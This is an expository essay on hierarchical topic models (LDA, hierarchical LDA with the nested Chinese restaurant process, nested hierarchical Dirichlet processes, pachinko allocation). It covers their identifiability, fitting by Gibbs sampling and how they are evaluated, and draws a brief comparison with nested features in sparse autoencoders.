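# Hierarchical topic models, anchor words and the recovery of nested features

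## Topic models, sparse dictionaries and what recovering a tree means

A topic model is a statistical model of a collection of documents. It represents each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over a vocabulary. A topic about sport, for example, would give high probability to "game" and "team" and almost none to "mortgage". Software estimates the topics from unlabeled text, and researchers use them to sort, search and summarize collections too large to read.

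A hierarchical topic model also arranges the topics, usually in a tree with general topics near the top (the root) and specialized ones further down, such as sport above hockey and baseball. Programs that fit these models return a tree for any text, even text with no tree-like organization, so a plausible tree may come from the documents, the form of the model, the analyst's settings or the random numbers that started the computation. A similar doubt has come up in research on language models, where sparse autoencoders break a network's internal vectors into a large dictionary of features, some more general than others. Before asking where a tree came from, we need to define what it means to recover one, which takes some notation.

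### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Most topic models discard word order and represent each document as a bag of words, which lists how often each word of the vocabulary occurs in it. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same bag. Such a model can use only information about which words occur in the same documents.

The standard example is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). It is a recipe for producing the bag of words of one document, given a set of topics:

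1. Draw the document weights, the proportions in which this document mixes the topics, from a Dirichlet distribution. (A Dirichlet distribution produces lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to one, such as 70% sport and 30% finance.)
2. For each word position in the document, draw a topic, using the document weights as the probabilities.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's distribution over the vocabulary.

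The model draws a topic separately for each word, so one document can contain several topics. An older model, the mixture of unigrams, draws a single topic for the whole document. The parameters of the Dirichlet distribution control how mixed the documents are. If all of them equal one, every combination of topic weights is equally likely. If they are below one, most documents concentrate on a few topics. In the basic model, the analyst fixes the number of topics in advance.

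Nobody believes that people write this way. Fitting the model means inferring the topics and weights that could have produced the observed word counts. Blei and colleagues said in a footnote that they made "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their use in representing distributions over words. Much of the later literature has been less cautious, and a tree of topics is easy to read as a map of a subject.

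### The factorization, and why it has more than one answer

Averaging over steps 2 and 3 removes the randomness and leaves simple algebra. If a document gives 70% of its weight to sport and 30% to finance, the expected frequency of "game" in it is 0.7 times the probability of "game" under sport plus 0.3 times its probability under finance. Doing this for all words and all documents at once gives a product of two matrices, which Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, write as

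Ω = AW.

Here Ω holds the expected frequency of every word in every document, with one column per document. A is the topic-word matrix, with words as rows and topics as columns. W holds each document's topic weights, again with one column per document. All entries are nonnegative, and every column in all three matrices sums to one. The observed word frequencies vary around Ω, widely when documents are short. If we ignore that noise for now and assume we know Ω exactly, can we recover A and W?

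In general they could not. Take any invertible square matrix M with one row and column per topic. Then

AW = (AM)(M⁻¹W),

so AM and M⁻¹W fit the expected frequencies exactly as well as A and W do. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, start from this ambiguity and describe the study of identifiability as the search for conditions that remove most of the possible matrices M. Topic models already come with some conditions. The new factors must be nonnegative, since they hold probabilities, and their columns must sum to one, which holds whenever the columns of M do. These requirements exclude many choices of M. They rarely exclude all of them.

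Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and two topics, sport and hockey. In one version of the model, the hockey topic contains only the words that hockey adds to sport ("narrow hockey"). In another, the hockey topic is an equal mix of sport and narrow hockey ("broad hockey").

| | game | team | puck | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow hockey | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
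| Broad hockey | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected frequencies, document 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected frequencies, document 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With narrow hockey, document 1 is 80% sport and 20% hockey, and document 2 is 60% sport and 40% hockey. With broad hockey, document 1 is 60% sport and 40% hockey, and document 2 is 20% sport and 80% hockey. Both versions give exactly the frequencies in the table. The matrix that converts the narrow topics into the broad ones has columns (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and its inverse converts the narrow weights (s, h) into the broad weights (s − h, 2h). These are nonnegative when s is at least h. If this holds for every document in the corpus, both versions fit equally well, and adding more documents of the same sort would not distinguish them.

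In the general two-topic case, M has two free parameters. *Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (2016) writes out M and its inverse, and notes that M may contain negative numbers as long as the two factors do not. The range of these parameters depends on the extremes in the data. It is narrower when a word is much more likely under one topic than the other, or when a document is almost entirely about one topic.

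Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, describe the same ambiguity geometrically. Each document's expected frequencies are a point in space, and the topics are the corners of a shape that encloses all the points (a line segment for two topics, a triangle for three). If the documents fill only the middle of the shape, many different segments or triangles enclose them, each giving a different set of topics.

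A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its parameters uniquely, apart from the order in which the topics are numbered. A claim of identifiability always needs its conditions stated with it. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that a factorization can be identifiable under one criterion for choosing among the candidates and not under another. One well-known condition is that every topic has an anchor word, a word with positive probability in that topic alone. The broad version above fails this condition because "game" and "team" occur in both topics.

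Another approach is to assume that the distribution of the document weights is known, as it is in LDA once the analyst has set the Dirichlet parameters. Chen and colleagues note that if this distribution covers every possible combination of weights, identifiability needs only very mild conditions, for instance that no topic is a linear combination of the others. But the assumed distribution can determine which topics are recovered. Suppose that the weight of narrow hockey is spread evenly between zero and one half across the corpus. The weight of broad hockey is then spread evenly between zero and one, exactly as under a Dirichlet distribution with both parameters equal to one. Given enough text, LDA with those settings will favour broad hockey, so the analyst's choice of parameters, made before seeing any documents, determines whether the hockey topic contains the words of sport.

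### Three things called a topic hierarchy

The choice between a narrow and a broad hockey topic matters more when the topics form a tree, because writers use "topic hierarchy" for at least three different arrangements, and the two versions belong to different ones.

In a shared-vocabulary tree, each node holds the words common to the documents below it. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007) built their hierarchical version of LDA on this idea in *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies*. Each document follows one path from the root and takes its words from the topics along that path. A sport node holds "game" and "team", which appear in both hockey and baseball documents, and the hockey node beneath it holds "puck" and "ice". Parent and child therefore tend to have different top words. The root topic is available to every document, so it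 holds words that are useful across the whole collection.

In a summary tree, a node describes its descendants. Hierarchical clustering produces such trees by merging similar items, then merging the resulting groups until only one remains. A sport node in such a tree is something like an average of hockey and baseball, containing "game" and also some "puck" and some "bat". Its most probable words overlap with those of its children, and the hockey node is the broad one. Blei and colleagues draw this contrast and insist that the internal nodes of their model are not summaries of their children.

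In a co-occurrence tree, a node groups topics that tend to appear in the same documents. The pachinko allocation model uses such nodes: Li and McCallum, in *Pachinko Allocation*, define an interior node as a correlation among its children, and in the four-level version that Mimno, Li and McCallum (2007) describe in *Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation*, the grouping nodes, or super-topics, produce no words at all. A super-topic might link hockey with sports injuries because the same articles discuss both. Neither of the two is a kind of the other, and "above" in the diagram means only "tends to bring together". (Strictly, pachinko allocation uses a graph in which a topic can have several parents, of which a tree is a special case.)

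A corpus may support one of these arrangements and not another. Two topics can have nearly disjoint vocabularies and still occur very often in the same documents, which gives them a common super-topic but almost no shared words to put in a parent node. Topics can also share much of their vocabulary and never occur in the same document. A claim to have found "the hierarchy" in a collection is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of tree is meant.

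### Whether the topics, the tree and the algorithm succeed

Even after we fix what the tree means, three questions remain separate: whether the data determine the topics, whether the data determine the tree, and whether the algorithm finds either.

Recovering the topics comes first because they are the nodes of the tree. If narrow and broad versions of the hockey topic are equally good, it's unclear which one to place in the tree. But recovering the topics does not guarantee recovering the tree, because the equation Ω = AW has no term for it. In a shared-vocabulary tree, the arrangement appears only through zeros in W. A document on the hockey path, for example, can give weight only to the root, sport and hockey. Now suppose that hockey is sport's only child and that every document reaching sport goes on to hockey. The two topics are then available to exactly the same documents, so they can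 trade places in the tree without changing the factorization. Only a further assumption, such as how many words come from each level of the path, can put one above the other. Summary trees have a similar problem, since two analysts who agree on every topic can still build different trees if they measure topic similarity differently.

Blei and colleagues describe a general tension in learning without labels. The learner needs assumptions to make the problem well posed, but assumptions that are too strong shape the discovered structure more than the data do.

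The question about the algorithm arises even when the other two have good answers. The expectation-maximization algorithm, a common way of fitting topic models, improves a guess step by step, and Ke and colleagues warn that it may not stop at the intended pair A and W. Hierarchical LDA has no exact formula for the probable trees given a corpus, so its users approximate them by random sampling. If two runs end in different trees, the data might allow both, or at least one run might have stopped too early. Agreement between runs is also ambiguous, because they share the same model and usually the same settings.

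### Sparse autoencoders and nested features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) puts vectors where a topic model has word counts. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers for each piece of text it reads, its activations; an embedding model produces one such list for a whole document. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each of these vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard form given by Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, with the letters changed slightly to avoid a clash with A and W, the two halves are

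f(x) = σ(E(x − b)) and x̂ = D f(x) + b.

The encoder, on the left, takes the vector x, subtracts a fixed offset b, multiplies by a matrix E, and applies a function σ that sets many values to zero and returns no negative ones. The result f(x) has one number, called an activation, for each unit, or latent, of the autoencoder. On the right, each column of the dictionary D is the direction for one latent. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus the offset b.

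Training adjusts E, D and b to make a loss small. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, use a form equivalent to

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ makes the activations fewer and weaker but also makes the reconstruction worse. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input.

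If we leave out the offset and stack many vectors side by side, we again get a product, a dictionary times a table of activations, much like topics times document weights. Three differences affect identifiability. Activations need not sum to one, so doubling a direction and halving its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and a dictionary can at best be determined up to relabelling and scale. Directions may contain negative numbers, so the dictionary lacks the nonnegativity constraint that topic models place on M. And the dictionary usually has more directions than the vector has entries, so even with D known, many different sets of activations would rebuild the same vector, and choosing among them depends mostly on sparsity.

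A feature is a property of the input that the model is supposed to represent. In a tree of features, each child is nested in its parent, which means the child is never present without the parent. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses fruit as a parent, with apple, banana and pear as its children. Any text about an apple is about a fruit, though much text about fruit doesn't mention apples. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same relation using sets, where the inputs that contain the child are a subset of those that contain the parent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a way to make artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which researchers sample a child feature only when its parent is active and then add up the directions of all the active features. A vector for "apple" is then the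 sum of a fruit direction and an apple direction.

A trained autoencoder, though, lets us inspect only its latents, which are not the same as features. A common test for whether one latent is the parent of another is activation coverage, the fraction of inputs activating the supposed child that also activate the supposed parent. The pair counts as nested if this fraction exceeds a chosen threshold. Cao and colleagues regard high coverage as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a latent that fires on every input covers every other latent perfectly, whatever either of them represents.

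Sparse dictionaries have the same ambiguity as the hockey topic. A dictionary might have one direction for fruit and another for what is specific to apples, and use both on text about apples. Or its apple direction might already include fruit, so the fruit latent can stay at zero on that text. This failure is known as feature absorption. Both dictionaries rebuild the vector exactly, but the second uses one active latent instead of two.

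## The nested Chinese restaurant process and hierarchical LDA

Nobody knows in advance how many branches a collection of documents needs, and there are far too many possible trees to fit each one in turn. Blei and colleagues therefore use a prior, which assigns a probability to every tree before looking at any text. Combining the prior with the documents gives the posterior, the probability of each tree given the text. An inferred tree therefore depends on the prior as well as the documents, and this prior is simple enough to work out by hand.

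### Tables, restaurants and paths

The Chinese restaurant process divides items into groups without fixing the number of groups. Imagine a restaurant with infinitely many tables, which customers enter one at a time. The first customer takes the first table. The nth customer then chooses with probabilities

P(occupied table i) = nᵢ / (γ + n − 1)

P(new table) = γ / (γ + n − 1),

where nᵢ is the number of people already at table i and γ is a positive number. With γ = 1 and four customers seated three and one, the fifth joins the table of three with probability 3/5, joins the table of one with probability 1/5, and starts a new table with probability 1/5.

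Crowded tables attract more customers, and new tables become rarer as the restaurant fills. For γ = 1, the expected number of tables is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., with one term per customer, so a thousand customers occupy between seven and eight tables on average. The order of arrival does not affect the probability of a seating arrangement. With γ = 1, for example, the probability that one particular customer out of four sits alone while the other three share a table is 1/12, whether that customer arrived second or last. Software can therefore take any document out of the tree and treat it as the latest arrival.

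To get a tree, suppose that every table holds a card with the name of another restaurant, and that no two cards share a name. A tourist picks a table in the root restaurant on the first evening, goes to the restaurant on its card the next evening, picks a table there by the same rule, and so on. The restaurants are the nodes of the tree, the tourists are documents, and each tourist's sequence of restaurants is a path. Say the three tourists at the larger table went on to a restaurant where they split two and one. A fifth tourist takes the busiest path with probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3. (The second denominator is 4 because this tourist is only the fourth to visit that restaurant.) The full list of options is short:

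| First evening | Second evening | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Table of three | Table of two | 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.30 |
| Table of three | Table of one | 3/5 × 1/4 = 0.15 |
| Table of three | New table | 3/5 × 1/4 = 0.15 |
| Table of one | Table of one | 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.10 |
| Table of one | New table | 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.10 |
| New table | New table | 1/5 × 1 = 0.20 |

So the fifth document has a 45% chance of adding a branch somewhere, before anyone has looked at its words.

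### How a document gets its words

Hierarchical LDA (hLDA) attaches a topic to each node. Blei, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*, first described it for trees of a fixed depth, and the later version lets paths go down forever. The recipe is:

1. For each node, draw a topic from a Dirichlet distribution over the vocabulary.
2. For each document, draw a path from the nested Chinese restaurant process.
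3. Draw the document's weights over the levels of that path.
4. For each word position, draw a level using those weights, then draw the word from the topic at that level of the path.

Step 3 uses a construction known as stick-breaking. Start with a stick of length one and break off a random fraction V₁, which becomes the weight of the root. Break a fraction V₂ off what remains for the second level, and continue. The weight of level k is therefore

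θₖ = Vₖ (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂) ... (1 − Vₖ₋₁).

The setting m is the average of the fractions, and π determines how closely they cluster around it. With m at one half, the average weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the analyst stops at three levels, the third gets the remaining weight, so the averages are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

This step provides the ordering that the equation Ω = AW lacks, so it can determine whether sport or its only child, hockey, goes on top. In the unlimited version with m set to one half, each level has on average twice the weight of the level below, so the posterior favours putting the topic that accounts for more words above the other. That is an assumption about how people write, and it may well be wrong for some subjects.

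Blei and colleagues do not define abstraction formally, and a word's level depends only on how the corpus uses it. They print the abstract of a 1986 paper on the maximum-flow problem with each word's level marked. "The" and "of" are at the root, "algorithm" and "time" are in the middle, and "graphs" and "vertex" are at the bottom, roughly as one would hope. But "concept" is at the root too, and "original" is at the bottom.

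### The two moves of the Gibbs sampler

Fitting the model means inferring, from the words, the paths and levels that could have produced them. Gibbs sampling does this by repeatedly redrawing one unknown while holding the others at their current values. The hLDA sampler stores only each document's path and each word's level. It averages over the topics and level weights algebraically, and a topic can be reconstructed afterwards from the word counts at its node.

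The first move redraws the level of a single word. For each level, the sampler multiplies the document's usage of that level, estimated from its other words, by the word's frequency in the topic at that level, estimated from all other assignments. For example, the word "game" might appear in a document on the path root, sport, hockey, whose usage of the three levels is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the frequency of "game" in the three topics is 0.001, 0.05 and 0.01, the products are 0.0005, 0.015 and 0.002, so "game" goes to the sport topic with probability 0.015/0.0175, or about 86%.

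The second move redraws a document's path. The sampler removes the document from the tree, keeps its words at their current levels, and scores every possible path. There is one path for each leaf and one for each node where a new branch could start, which makes six in the example above. Each score is the prior probability of the path times the probability of the document's words, level by level, given the words from other documents assigned to those topics. A new node has no words yet, so the probability there depends only on the Dirichlet prior. The sampler draws the complete path at once because the options at each level depend on the choice above.

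In practice, the words tend to outweigh the prior at this step. If the prior makes one path three times as probable as another, their natural log prior probabilities differ by only 1.1. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models* that the log probability of a document's words can differ by hundreds between paths, which makes the draw almost deterministic.

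The comparison between paths favors a document's current path, because its word levels have adapted to that path. Another path may suit the document better overall but still score worse with those levels. Chen and colleagues therefore average over possible levels when choosing paths in the early iterations, which improved prediction. Whole branches can also get stuck. If a node combines two subjects and already has a subtree, separating the subjects means creating a sibling and moving some of the descendants to it. This is very hard to do by relocating one document at a time.

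Given unlimited time, the sampler would visit trees in proportion to their posterior probability. On text from the Journal of the ACM, a computer science journal, Blei and colleagues ran it for 10,000 iterations and discarded the first 2,000. To choose a single tree, they take the sampled state with the highest probability, noting that users commonly restart the sampler a few times and keep the best result. They justify this by saying that a local optimum often gives a useful representation of complicated data. That is reasonable for browsing a collection, but being useful is a much weaker standard than recovering the true tree.

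### Trees from three journals

Blei and colleagues fitted hLDA to abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM* (JACM), *Psychological Review*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They limited the trees to three levels to make them easier to display.

| | JACM | Psychological Review | PNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1987–2004 | 1967–2003 | 1991–2001 |
| Abstracts | 536 | 1,272 | 12,913 |
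| Words in the vocabulary | 1,539 | 1,971 | 7,200 |
| Total words | 68,000 | 136,000 | 2.3 million |
| Topics in the tree | 25 | 52 | 56 |

The JACM tree has a root full of function words, and the topics below it resemble databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking. Networking then divides into verification and queuing. The second level of the psychology tree separates behavioural, social and cognitive psychology, while the PNAS tree has groups for neuroscience, immunology, population genetics and enzymology. The software received no titles, keywords or subject labels, so the groups must reflect patterns in which words occur together.

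The evidence for how the topics are arranged is weaker. Readers judged the trees by the five or so most probable words at each node, and nobody compared the parent-child links with an independent classification of the papers. A flat clustering of the abstracts might also separate immunology from neuroscience. Blei and colleagues stress that the same algorithm with the same settings gives very different trees for different corpora, but they lowered γ for PNAS to keep the tree to a reasonable size. We therefore can't tell from the 56 topics in that tree whether PNAS covers about as many subjects as *Psychological Review*.

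### Predicting held-out documents

A more demanding test is to fit the model on some documents and measure how probable it makes others. Blei and colleagues did this on the JACM abstracts with five-fold cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the corpus in turn. They left the depth unlimited and inferred the model's settings along with the tree. The most probable size was about 140 topics, or roughly one for every four abstracts, compared with 25 topics in their earlier three-level tree of the same 536 abstracts.

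They then fitted ordinary LDA with various numbers of topics around 140. hLDA gave the held-out abstracts significantly higher probability than LDA did at every number they tried. But they expected LDA to do better with large corpora and large numbers of topics, because it lets a document mix any topics, whereas hLDA confines each document to the topics on one path. They describe the comparison as centred on hLDA because they chose the range of topic numbers from the hLDA fit.

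The result shows that a restrictive model can predict better than a flexible one. With 140 topics, LDA allows many possible mixtures, and a few hundred short abstracts provide little data for choosing among them. Confining each abstract to one path through the topic tree rules out most of these mixtures but evidently keeps the ones that matter most for prediction.

It's less clear how much of hLDA's advantage comes from the tree. Blei and colleagues left function words in the text, and a random sample of topics from a 50-topic LDA model had "the" and "of" near the top of almost every one. hLDA can put such words in its root topic, which all documents share. Some of its advantage could come from that one topic, in which case a flat model with a background topic might do nearly as well. Comparing hLDA with such a model, or with a tree whose lower branches had been shuffled and refitted, would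 help separate the effect of the shared topic from that of the rest of the tree.

Even if trees in general clearly performed better, that would not show which tree is right, because held-out probability depends on the expected word frequencies, and two arrangements can give the same frequencies. For example, swapping the sport and hockey topics leaves the frequencies unchanged. The estimate for each held-out set may also be unreliable, because it was a harmonic mean of sampled probabilities, which a few very small values can dominate.

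In *Variational Inference for the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*, Wang and Blei fit the same model without sampling. They use variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simpler distribution to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. Their algorithm also grows new branches, prunes paths that almost no documents use, and merges paths that attract nearly the same documents. For a fair comparison, they restarted the Gibbs sampler 200 times and kept the best run. Gibbs sampling predicted better, assigning held-out words 4% to 8% more probability on average, depending on the journal. Wang and Blei found the two methods' topic trees quite similar, but they judged this by eye from drawings of the trees.

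### Giving each word its own path

The single path is hLDA's most restrictive assumption. Paisley, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, illustrate the problem with an article about an injured player on a sports website and another about athletic injuries in a medical journal. Both use words from sport and medicine, but neither subject is part of the other. If each article has only one path, the model must either put medical words below sport for the first and sporting words below medicine for the second, or create a blended topic. Articles purely about medicine still need their own medical branch, so the same vocabulary appears in several parts of the tree, and each copy of a topic is estimated from fewer documents.

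The constraint is severe in a three-level tree, where each document has only three topics and one of them is the root. Adding levels gives each document more topics, but the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. So a medical topic may appear beneath sport because the medical words in some documents could not be assigned anywhere else. Its position need not mean that medicine is a kind of sport, or reflect a pattern in the corpus as a whole.

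The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP) uses one tree for the whole corpus but gives each document its own probabilities for moving through it. At every node, the document draws a new set of probabilities for the children, centred on those of the shared tree. A parameter β controls how concentrated the document's probabilities are. When β is small, most of a document's words take the same child at each node, and as β approaches zero they all follow one path, as in hLDA.

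Each word starts at the top of the tree. At each node it either stops and is drawn from that node's topic, or continues to one of the children. Suppose a document sends 60% of its words to sport and 40% to medicine. At the medicine node, a third of the arriving words stop, and 90% of the rest continue to a topic on injuries, where half stop. The medicine topic therefore supplies 0.4 × 1/3, or about 13% of the document, and the injuries topic supplies 0.4 × 2/3 × 0.9 × 1/2, or 12%. Other topics below medicine supply about 15%. The remaining 60% comes from the sport branch, whose topics don't need to include medical words.

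Paisley and colleagues compared this model with hLDA on the same three journals, using 5,000 of the PNAS abstracts. The scores are average log probabilities per held-out word, so values closer to zero are better. The hLDA scores come from Wang and Blei.

| Model and fitting method | JACM | Psychological Review | PNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA, Gibbs sampling | −5.392 | −5.783 | −6.496 |
| hLDA, variational | −5.433 | −5.843 | −6.574 |
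| nHDP, variational | −5.405 | −5.674 | −6.304 |

On JACM, the new model matches the Gibbs sampler or does slightly worse. It gives each held-out word about 21% more probability on PNAS and about 12% more on *Psychological Review*. Paisley and colleagues suggest that the benefit increases with corpus size and document length. This fits their argument, but three journals are limited evidence. The comparison also doesn't control for the number of topics, so part of the gain may come from a larger tree.

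They then fitted the nHDP to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages. To handle this many documents, the algorithm updates the topics from one small random batch of documents at a time. It also selects a small subtree for each document first, so it doesn't have to consider every node for every word. One pass through the *Times* articles took about 20 hours on a desktop computer. They fitted each test document's weights on 90% of its words and predicted the other 10%. The nHDP predicted better than both LDA and a flat model that infers its own number of topics. An average *New York Times* article used roughly 12 topics, to varying degrees, whereas a three-level hLDA tree would have allowed only three. The sports branch divided into individual sports and then, apparently, into teams.

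Some of that hierarchy was present before the model was fitted. Paisley and colleagues initialized the tree by sorting a sample of documents into 20 clusters, subtracting each cluster's average word frequencies from its members, and dividing what remained in each cluster into 10 groups, then each of those into 5. This produced a three-level tree of 1,220 topics. Fitting changed the topics and left many almost unused. The sensitivity tests varied the settings of the prior but not the starting tree, so we don't know how different the final branches would have been with another starting tree.

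Letting documents mix branches also weakens the tree's constraint on the document weights W, because the nHDP puts small numbers where hLDA has zeros. The tree only makes a document that uses one topic in a branch more likely to use others nearby, and a flat model with correlated topics could express much the same tendency.

### Fitting hLDA to the web

Chen and colleagues kept a single path per document and made hLDA much faster. The original sampler updates its word counts after every change, which is hard to do when many machines share the work. Holding the topics fixed during each pass lets the machines work separately but gives worse trees. A topic with few documents can change completely when one more arrives, and two machines may each create a new topic and then treat the two as one.

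Their compromise is to hold large topics, which change slowly, fixed for a pass while continuously updating the small ones. In a test on *New York Times* articles with the size threshold at 64 documents, 427 large topics covered 99.7% of the documents, so the machines had few counts to exchange. Prediction was about as good as with the original method. On a 3,000-document subset, 70 iterations took 38 seconds on a single thread, while the standard public software took 4,200 seconds, about 111 times as long.

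Chen and colleagues used 50 machines to fit a five-level tree of 1,722 topics to 131 million web pages, containing 28 billion words, in seven hours. A travel topic had children about islands, India and vacations, with "ferry" and "diving" under islands. These children divide the subject in three different ways, by type of place, by country and by reason for travelling, although the groups look sensible.

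The size of the tree remained uncertain even with more data and faster machines. Chen and colleagues report that hLDA produces different numbers of topics on different runs, even with identical settings. To compare algorithms fairly, they had to fit each one under many settings and plot its prediction error against the number of topics it produced.

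## Pachinko allocation and graphs of correlated topics

The nHDP lets one document use several branches of the tree, but every topic below the root still has exactly one parent. Some subjects don't fit this structure. Mimno and colleagues give the example of machine learning, which researchers use in both computer vision and natural language processing. A tree can hold a single machine-learning topic only if vision and language processing both sit below it. Otherwise, words about machine learning end up in several topics. The pachinko allocation model (PAM) replaces the tree with a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows in which no route leads back to its starting point. A topic in this graph can have any number of parents.

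### A new descent for every word

Li and McCallum make the words of the vocabulary the leaves of the graph and the topics its interior nodes. (Pachinko is a Japanese game in which metal balls bounce down through a collection of pins.) Each interior node has a Dirichlet distribution over its children, and the model produces a document in two steps:

1. At every interior node, draw the document's probabilities for moving to each child.
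2. For each word position, start at the root and use these probabilities to choose one child after another until reaching a word.

Pachinko allocation with a root, one layer of topics and a layer of words is LDA. In their experiments, Li and McCallum add a layer of super-topics between the root and the ordinary topics, which they call sub-topics. Each sub-topic keeps the same word probabilities throughout the corpus, so the model draws new probabilities for each document only at the root and the super-topics.

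They illustrate the idea with four sub-topics: cooking, health, insurance and drugs. One super-topic links cooking with health, and another links health, insurance and drugs. Suppose a document draws probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two super-topics, and the following probabilities below them:

| Sub-topic | Through the cooking and health super-topic | Through the health, insurance and drugs super-topic | Total weight |
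|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Health | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Insurance | 0 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Drugs | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.06 |

In general, the weight of sub-topic j is Σᵢ rᵢsᵢⱼ, where rᵢ is the document's probability for super-topic i and sᵢⱼ is that super-topic's probability for sub-topic j. These weights form the document's column in W. Health has one column in the topic-word matrix A, however many parents it has. The super-topics have no columns in A because they produce no words. The cooking and health super-topic represents how those topics occur together, not a broader subject that contains them.

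Super-topics affect the text only through W, so sometimes the text provides no information about them. Suppose the first super-topic has Dirichlet parameters of 2 for cooking and 1 for health, the second has 1 for each of its three sub-topics, and the root has 3 for each super-topic. Each root parameter then equals the sum of the parameters below it, so by a standard property of the Dirichlet distribution, the total weights follow a single Dirichlet with parameters 2, 2, 1 and 1. No amount of text could distinguish this model from flat LDA with those parameters, or from a graph that paired cooking with insurance and health with drugs, with parameters of 2 and 1 in each pair, because all three produce the same distribution of documents.

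Li and McCallum's settings are far from this case. They fix the root's parameters at 0.01 so that each document uses only a few super-topics, which they say tends to make the super-topics more interpretable. Sub-topics then share a super-topic when they tend to appear in the same documents. The assumption that each document uses only a few super-topics is sensible, but the analyst makes it before seeing the text.

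To fit the model, a Gibbs sampler redraws the super-topic and sub-topic of one word at a time, and after each pass it re-estimates the super-topics' Dirichlet parameters. Every super-topic is connected to every sub-topic from the start, so these parameters are the only part of the graph learned from the data. A large parameter marks a strong link. If no word were assigned to a link during one pass, the link's parameter would fall to zero and no word could be assigned to it later, so Li and McCallum add a small amount to every link to prevent this.

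Li and McCallum fitted PAM with 50 super-topics and 100 sub-topics to 4,000 abstracts from Rexa, a search engine for research papers. A sub-topic about scheduling appeared with one about software agents and also with one about distributed systems. All the super-topics they show shared a sub-topic of generic words such as "abstract", "paper" and "approach". hLDA would put such words in its root, but PAM puts them at the bottom of the graph, so a topic's height in PAM is a poor guide to how general it is.

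The links between a super-topic and its sub-topics can also mean different things. In a longer manuscript from 2008, Li and McCallum fitted PAM to 1.3 million Rexa documents, using a faster sampler that skips unlikely routes. One super-topic grouped speech recognition with neural networks, which are separate but related subjects, while another grouped different aspects of economics.

### How much the super-topics help

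For a test with human judges, Li and McCallum used 1,647 abstracts from NIPS, a machine learning conference. They matched PAM's sub-topics with the most similar topics from a 100-topic LDA model and asked five people which topic in each pair was more coherent and specific. In one pair, both topics began with "control" and "systems", but PAM's also had "robot" and "environment" among its top words, whereas LDA's had "based" and "direct". All five judges preferred PAM in five of the 25 pairs, and there was no pair in which all five preferred LDA. In the text of the paper, PAM won a majority in 19 pairs, but in the table it won 16 and LDA won 9, which add up to the correct total of 25. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for PAM.

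Prediction of held-out NIPS abstracts gave clearer differences. LDA did best with 40 topics and got worse with more, while PAM did best with 160 sub-topics. The comparison also included a flat model that infers its own number of topics, and the correlated topic model, which has no upper level but estimates a correlation for every pair of topics. The 2008 manuscript converts the best results into bits per word, where lower is better:

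| Model | Bits per word |
|---|---|
| LDA | 11.43 |
| Flat model with an inferred number of topics | 11.43 |
| Correlated topic model | 11.31 |
| PAM | 11.29 |

PAM gives each word about 10% more probability than LDA, but only about 1.4% more than the correlated topic model. Li and McCallum report that both differences are statistically significant. The correlated topic model, which models correlations between pairs of topics, therefore achieves most of PAM's improvement over LDA. Increasing the number of super-topics from 20 to 50 did not significantly improve prediction.

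The comparison with LDA has another weakness. Li and McCallum fitted PAM's super-topic parameters to the data but left all of LDA's document-level Dirichlet parameters at one, which makes every mixture of topics equally likely. With 160 topics, this prior puts most of its probability on mixtures of far more topics than a short abstract probably covers. An LDA model with fitted parameters would have shown how much of PAM's gain depends on super-topics.

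The method of estimating these probabilities is also unreliable. It draws 1,000 random topic mixtures from the fitted model and averages the probability of a test document under each one. *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (Wallach, Murray and colleagues, 2009) tested this method on LDA and found it unlikely to be accurate, because random mixtures drawn without looking at a document rarely fit it well. Mimno, a co-author of that study, had used the same method for hierarchical PAM, and the main test of nonparametric PAM also relies on it.

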